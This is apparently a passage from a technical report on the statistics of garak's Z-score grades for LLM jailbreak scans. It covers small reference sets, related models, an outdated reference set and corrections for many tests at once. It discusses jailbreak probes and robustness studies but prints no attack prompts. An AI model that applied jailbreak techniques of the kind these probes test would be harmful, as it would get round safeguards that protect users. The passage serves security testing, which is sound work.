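The percentages inferred from a Z-score would be uncertain even if pass rates exactly followed a bell curve, because the tester estimates the curve's centre and width from a small group of models. Many of garak's comparison models are also related, all date from spring 2025 or earlier, and a scan compares the candidate with them on dozens of tests at once.

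### Estimating a bell curve from a small group

Suppose pass rates across all language models are normally distributed, and a tester draws n reference models from that population at random. The candidate is simply one more draw. Its distance from the reference mean varies because the candidate differs from the true average, and also because the reference mean does. The variance of that distance is therefore 1 + 1/n times the variance of a single model's pass rate. The tester then divides by an estimated standard deviation, which may be too small. The t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, allows for this:

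share of ordinary models with Z below −k = chance that a t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom is below −k/√(1 + 1/n)

| Reference models | Below −1 | Below −2 | Below −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.6% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 4.4% | 0.94% |
| 23 | 16.9% | 3.2% | 0.38% |
| 120 | 16.1% | 2.4% | 0.17% |
| Mean and standard deviation known exactly | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.13% |

With 23 models, a threshold of −1 flags only slightly more ordinary models than the normal curve predicts. A threshold of −2 flags about 40% more than predicted, and a threshold of −3 nearly three times as many. garak divides by 23 instead of 22 when it calculates the variance, which slightly raises the shares flagged at −1 and −2, to about 17.4% and 3.4%. A tester who wants to flag the worst 2.3% needs a threshold of about −2.2 with 23 reference models, −2.4 with ten and −3.1 with five.

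Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient's test score with those of a small control group. John Crawford and David Howell proposed the t-based method for this purpose in 1998. In *Single case research in neuropsychology*, Crawford and Garthwaite later compared five t-tests used in such studies. Three were the same test in different forms, and that test raised even more false alarms than a plain Z-score. Crawford and Howell's method kept false alarms at the intended rate. It is equivalent to checking whether the patient's score falls outside a prediction interval, the range in which the next observation should fall.

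A tester can easily make the mistake of dividing the candidate's distance by the standard error of the reference mean, which gave −3.4 for the invented candidate. That calculation is suited to averages, not single models. With ten reference models, a t-test that used it to flag 5% of ordinary candidates would flag 30%. The correct calculation divides the candidate's distance of −1.07 standard deviations by √1.1, which gives −1.02. The t distribution with nine degrees of freedom puts 17% of ordinary models below that value, compared with 14% from the normal curve and 18% from the candidate's rank.

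The t-based method still assumes that scores are normally distributed. In simulations, *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* found that heavy tails alone raised its false-alarm rate only modestly. Ceiling effects are worse. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* warns that tasks most healthy people do almost perfectly produce extremely skewed scores, which considerably raise the risk of false alarms when there are 20 or fewer controls. Most safety tests that are easy for models have the same kind of ceiling.

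### How far off the standard deviation can be

The figures in the table are averages over all the reference sets a tester might have drawn. The standard deviation of any one set is too large or too small, and this error affects every candidate later compared with that set. For 23 independent models from a normal population, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.77 to 1.42 times the estimate. For ten models, it runs from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate.

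For DanInTheWild, the garak probe whose scores are closest to a bell curve, uncertainty in the standard deviation is large enough to change a model's grade. The published standard deviation is 0.203, or 0.208 if the sum of squared deviations is divided by 22 instead of 23, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.29. A model with a pass rate of 0.10 has a Z-score of −1.40, which falls in garak's worst grade. The Z-score would be −1.8 with the lowest plausible standard deviation and −0.97 with the highest, and −0.97 is just outside the worst grade.

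A threshold of −2 is affected more. If the estimated standard deviation is as far below the true value as the interval allows, the threshold is only 1.4 true standard deviations below the mean, and 8% of ordinary models fall below it. If the estimate is as far above the true value as the interval allows, only 0.5% do. A tester with one reference set cannot tell whether the estimate is too small or too large.

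Heavy tails widen the interval, because a few extreme models then determine most of the standard deviation. Statisticians measure the weight of the tails by kurtosis, κ, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The approximate standard error of the standard deviation, as a fraction of its true value, is:

½ × √(2/(n − 1) + (κ − 3)/n)

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which gives an error of 15% in the standard deviation for 23 models. An exponential distribution, which resembles the long tail of weak models in PandaBench, has a kurtosis of 9, and the error doubles to 30%. The error is smaller when scores form two clumps, because the kurtosis is lower. ThreatenJSON's kurtosis is only about 1.3, so its standard deviation is accurate to about 7%, but it can't be read as the width of a bell curve because the scores don't form one.

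### A candidate inside its own reference set

So far the candidate has been separate from the reference models. Some testers instead grade each model against a group that includes it, and garak does this whenever a user scans a model that is already one of its reference models. The model's own score then raises the standard deviation used to judge it.

The limit of (n − 1)/√n on a member's Z-score comes from the most extreme case, in which n − 1 models have identical scores and the last one is lower by d. It pulls the mean down by d/n, so its own distance from the mean is d(n − 1)/n. The squared distances of all n models add up to d²(n − 1)/n, and dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of d/√n. The Z-score is:

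−(d(n − 1)/n) / (d/√n) = −(n − 1)/√n

The gap d cancels out, and any variation among the other models only brings the Z-score closer to zero. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives a maximum of 3.02 for 11 observations. A three-sigma flag can therefore fire in a group of 11 models, but only if the other ten have almost identical scores. It can never fire in a smaller group. In garak's version, which divides by n, the limit is √(n − 1), which is exactly 3 for ten models and 4.69 for 23.

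Including a model in the mean and standard deviation used to score it also shrinks smaller distances. Among 23 models, one with a Z-score of −3 against the other 22 would get about −2.5 if it were included. If the invented candidate joins the ten reference models, its Z-score goes from −1.07 to −0.97, which would raise its relative grade from 1 to 2. The tester can avoid this by leaving the model out and recalculating the mean and standard deviation, which takes no new tests if they have kept the individual scores.

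### Twenty-three models, eleven lineages

A sample report from NVIDIA names the 23 models in garak's calibration of 28 May 2025. Grouped by the models that their names say they come from, they look like this:

| Lineage | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick (Meta); Dracarys Llama 3.1 70B (Abacus AI); Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B (NVIDIA) | 5 |
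| Qwen | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B and QwQ 32B (Alibaba); DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B (DeepSeek) | 4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B and Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral AI); Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B (NVIDIA) | 3 |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 1B and 27B (Google) | 2 |
| Granite | Granite 3.0 3B and 8B (IBM) | 2 |
| Phi | Phi-3.5 MoE and Phi-4 Mini (Microsoft) | 2 |
| One model each | Jamba 1.5 Mini (AI21 Labs), DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o (OpenAI), Palmyra Creative 122B (Writer), Zamba2 7B (Zyphra) | 5 |

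Garak's bag of models includes three each from Meta and Alibaba, although its stated limit is two per provider. The limit also doesn't account for related models from different providers. NVIDIA's two models are within the limit, but one is derived from Meta's Llama line and the other from Mistral's. DeepSeek's small model belongs to two families because DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to imitate R1.

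Relatives cause trouble because they tend to have similar scores, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. Survey statisticians express this with the design effect. If the sample consists of groups of m members, and r is the correlation between the scores of two members of the same group, the sample estimates the mean only as well as a smaller number of independent models would:

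effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

When the groups differ in size, m is the sum of their squared sizes divided by n. For garak's bag, m is (25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 5)/23, or 2.9. The effective size would be 23 if related models' scores were no more alike than those of unrelated ones (r = 0), and 7.9 if related models always had identical scores (r = 1).

### How alike related models are

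The best-controlled estimate of r comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took three base models from separate pretraining runs for each of 25 recipes for pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. They then gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

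The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the safety training for the remaining 19%. Two models that share a base have the first two sources of variance in common, so their correlation is about 0.81. For two that share only a recipe, it is about 0.49. The intervals around these percentages are wide, with the one for the data recipe running from 12% to 70%.

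These models had identical safety training. Abacus AI and NVIDIA presumably trained their Llama derivatives differently, so r could be lower for them. But developers' safety training differs far more between families than it did in this experiment, which raises r for models from one developer. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark provides a rough check on commercial models. Grouping its 31 models by developer gives an r of about 0.74, after correcting for the similarity that small groups show by chance.

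Garak's 23 models have an effective size of 9.5 if r is 0.74, 9.0 if r is 0.81, and 11.9 if r is 0.49. The 23 models therefore probably estimate the average about as well as ten unrelated models would. Still assuming a bell curve, the chance that an ordinary candidate with no relatives among them scores below −2 rises from 3.2% to roughly 5%.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also finds that refusal and compliance vary less within families than between them, and suggests that one model represents its lineage reasonably well. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the Llama models complied with harmful requests less than 0.12% of the time, so their rates could hardly differ, and because neither of the two statistical tests reached significance with so few models per family. Other families vary a great deal, as OpenAI's four models did in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark.

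The correlation also depends on the measure. Chang and colleagues compared which prompts each pair of models failed on. After correction for sampling noise, the correlation was 0.984 for two models with the same base, 0.811 for two from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for two trained on different data. When they repeated a pretraining run on their own hardware with the same random seed, the new models were only slightly closer to the original run's models than models from a different seed. Evidently, two models fail on the same prompts because they share the finished base model.

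Whether two models share a base matters for a scanner like garak, which grades one attack at a time. In a test of 91 jailbreak templates, the template that worked best against one model also worked best against a sibling from the same base in 67% of pairs. The figure was 27% when the two models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. On a narrow probe, a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.3 may therefore add little information beyond Llama 3.3 itself, while Llama 4 Maverick may add nearly as much as another company's model. Limiting the number of models per base would suit garak better than limiting the number per provider. The experiment tested no models above 1 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

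### When relatives hide a weakness

A candidate can also have relatives in the reference set. The model in NVIDIA's sample scan, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B, has five. Suppose that all Llama models share a weakness that no other family has. If the five in the bag score alike and the other 18 score alike, a new Llama derivative with the same weakness gets a Z-score of −1.90 under the two-clump formula, and a threshold of −2 misses it. If the bag held only two Llama models and the same 18 others, the candidate would get −3.0.

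Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement and sharing an architecture added 7.6, so most of the agreement was present without either. More accurate models agreed more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which three different companies developed, had an average correlation of 0.77.

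Such findings weaken the case for relying on one model to catch another's mistakes, but they are less of a problem for a sigma flag. If every pair of models is equally correlated, including each pair that contains the candidate, the shared part of the variation shifts the candidate's score and the reference mean by the same amount and cancels in the difference. The t calculation is then still exact, but the comparison can't detect a weakness that all the models share. Unequal correlation makes the calculation inaccurate, as when five of the models are Llamas and the candidate is not.

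A tester could try to choose reference models that are as different as possible. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) argue that the number of providers or families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, after removing the part explained by the answers' length and mix of characters. Among 38 models, pairs further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average partial correlation was a modest −0.22. Nobody appears to have tried the measure on jailbreaks. A set selected for variety might also exaggerate how much typical models differ, which would inflate the standard deviation and make flags rarer.

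### A reference set from spring 2025

All these calculations assume that the candidate comes from the same population as the reference models. A model released in late 2026 does not come from the population of models available by May 2025, and adding more models of that age to the reference set would not change this.

The calibration file shows how much one added model can matter. When the bag apparently grew from 22 models to 23, ThreatenJSON's mean rose from 0.333 to 0.362 and its standard deviation from 0.461 to 0.471. Multiplying each mean by the number of models and subtracting gives the added model's own score, which was 1.00 on ThreatenJSON and on three of the four other pairs that changed, and 0.83 on the fourth. On one of those pairs, the refusal detector for dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0, the addition of another company's model would have moved the Z-score of a candidate with a pass rate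 of 0.06 from −0.98 to −1.01, lowering its relative grade from 2 to 1.

A general improvement in models since then would matter far more. On DanInTheWild, the bag has a mean of 0.384 and a standard deviation of 0.203, so a candidate with a pass rate of 0.48 gets a standardized score of +0.47 and a relative grade of 4. If today's typical model resisted 70% of those attacks and the standard deviation were unchanged, the same candidate would get −1.08 against a current bag, and a relative grade of 1. The 70% is hypothetical, and no published calibration gives the true figure.

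The evidence on how models have changed is mixed. The newest models do very well in Gray Swan's misuse tests. NIST (2026) reported in July that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But Alibaba's Qwen3 models did worse in PandaBench than its older Qwen2.5 models, two of which are in garak's bag. A tester therefore cannot correct for the bag's age by adding a fixed amount to every Z-score.

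garak's developers have a reason for updating the bag rarely: each change makes new scans harder to compare with old ones. A company that scans its model every month wants to know whether a lower grade reflects its own changes, and with a fixed bag the reference figures cannot be the cause. But a fixed bag is good for measuring one model against its own past and poor for measuring it against its current competitors, and a relative grade claims to do the second. The proposal for garak's overall score left open whether to use the current calibration or the one stored in the report.

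When a new bag of reference models is ready, the developers could publish it alongside the old one for a while so that testers can use both. Each scan could then report two Z-scores for the same answers, one from each bag. Any difference between the scores would come entirely from the reference models.

### Twenty tests at once

An ordinary model's chance of scoring below −1 at least once rises from 82% with ten independent tests to 97% with 20, because 1 − 0.841²⁰ = 0.97. Over 20 tests, it scores below −1 about three times on average. Its chance of scoring below −2 at least once in 20 tests is 37%, or about 50% if the chance on each test is 3.4%, as it is for garak's 23 models.

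These low grades would often recur if the model were tested again. Most models really are weaker than their peers on three tests out of 20, so three low grades are not enough to conclude that a model is unusual overall.

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 20 tests, each test must use a limit of 0.25%, or a Z-score of about −2.8 on a normal curve. This is strict, and a safety tester can usually tolerate a few false alarms if most flags are correct.

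False-discovery control fits that aim better, because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the flags. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the i-th with 0.05 × i/M, where M is the number of tests. It then flags the test with the last p-value at or below its limit, and every test before it.

Here are the four lowest results for an invented model with 20 tests, where the other 16 Z-scores are all above −1:

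| Place | Z-score | p-value, normal curve | p-value, t with 23 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.4 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0.0013 | 0.0038 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.0062 | 0.0114 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | −1.6 | 0.0548 | 0.0658 | 0.0100 |

A threshold of −1 flags all four tests. The procedure flags three with normal p-values and two with t-based p-values, so an error that looked small on one test changes the result when the limits are this strict. Ranks are almost unusable here, because with 23 reference models the procedure would flag nothing unless the candidate scored below all of them on at least 17 of the 20 tests.

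The tester also has to decide which tests to group together. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which tries to train models not to flatter users, applies the procedure once to all 166 tests it reports. Seventy-seven remain significant, and on average no more than about four of those should be false positives. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of whether models have consistent preferences, applies the procedure separately to each model. Separate application suits a developer who scans one model, but a buyer who scans ten and looks for the worst result should treat all the tests as one group.

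### When the tests are correlated

A model's results on different tests are seldom independent. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds that a single factor largely describes how models refuse different kinds of harmful request, so a model that is weak on one topic tends to be weak on others. That finding concerns harmful topics, and attack techniques may have less in common. The tests also share a reference set, and if it happens to contain too few weak models, a weak candidate will look unusual on many tests at once.

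Positive correlation lowers the chance of at least one false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with four equally good models, which form six pairs. Six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 26% of the time, but in the paper's simulation this happens about 19% of the time, because the pairs share models. For the scan of 20 tests, a correlation of 0.5 between every two Z-scores would cut the chance that at least one score falls below −1 from 97% to 65%.

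The average number of low results stays at about three, however, so they are concentrated in fewer models. Ordinary models with any low results would average nearly five each. A reader might take five low grades as five separate pieces of evidence, although one underlying weakness could explain them all. Under the usual forms of positive dependence, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the share of flags that are false, but only on average, and a scan with one false flag is then more likely to have several.

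Correlation matters even more when a tester combines the tests. The design effect applies to tests as well as to models, so 20 tests with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information about a model's general level as 1.9 independent ones. About 8% of ordinary models would have an average Z-score of −1 or lower over those 20 tests, compared with about four in a million if the tests were independent.
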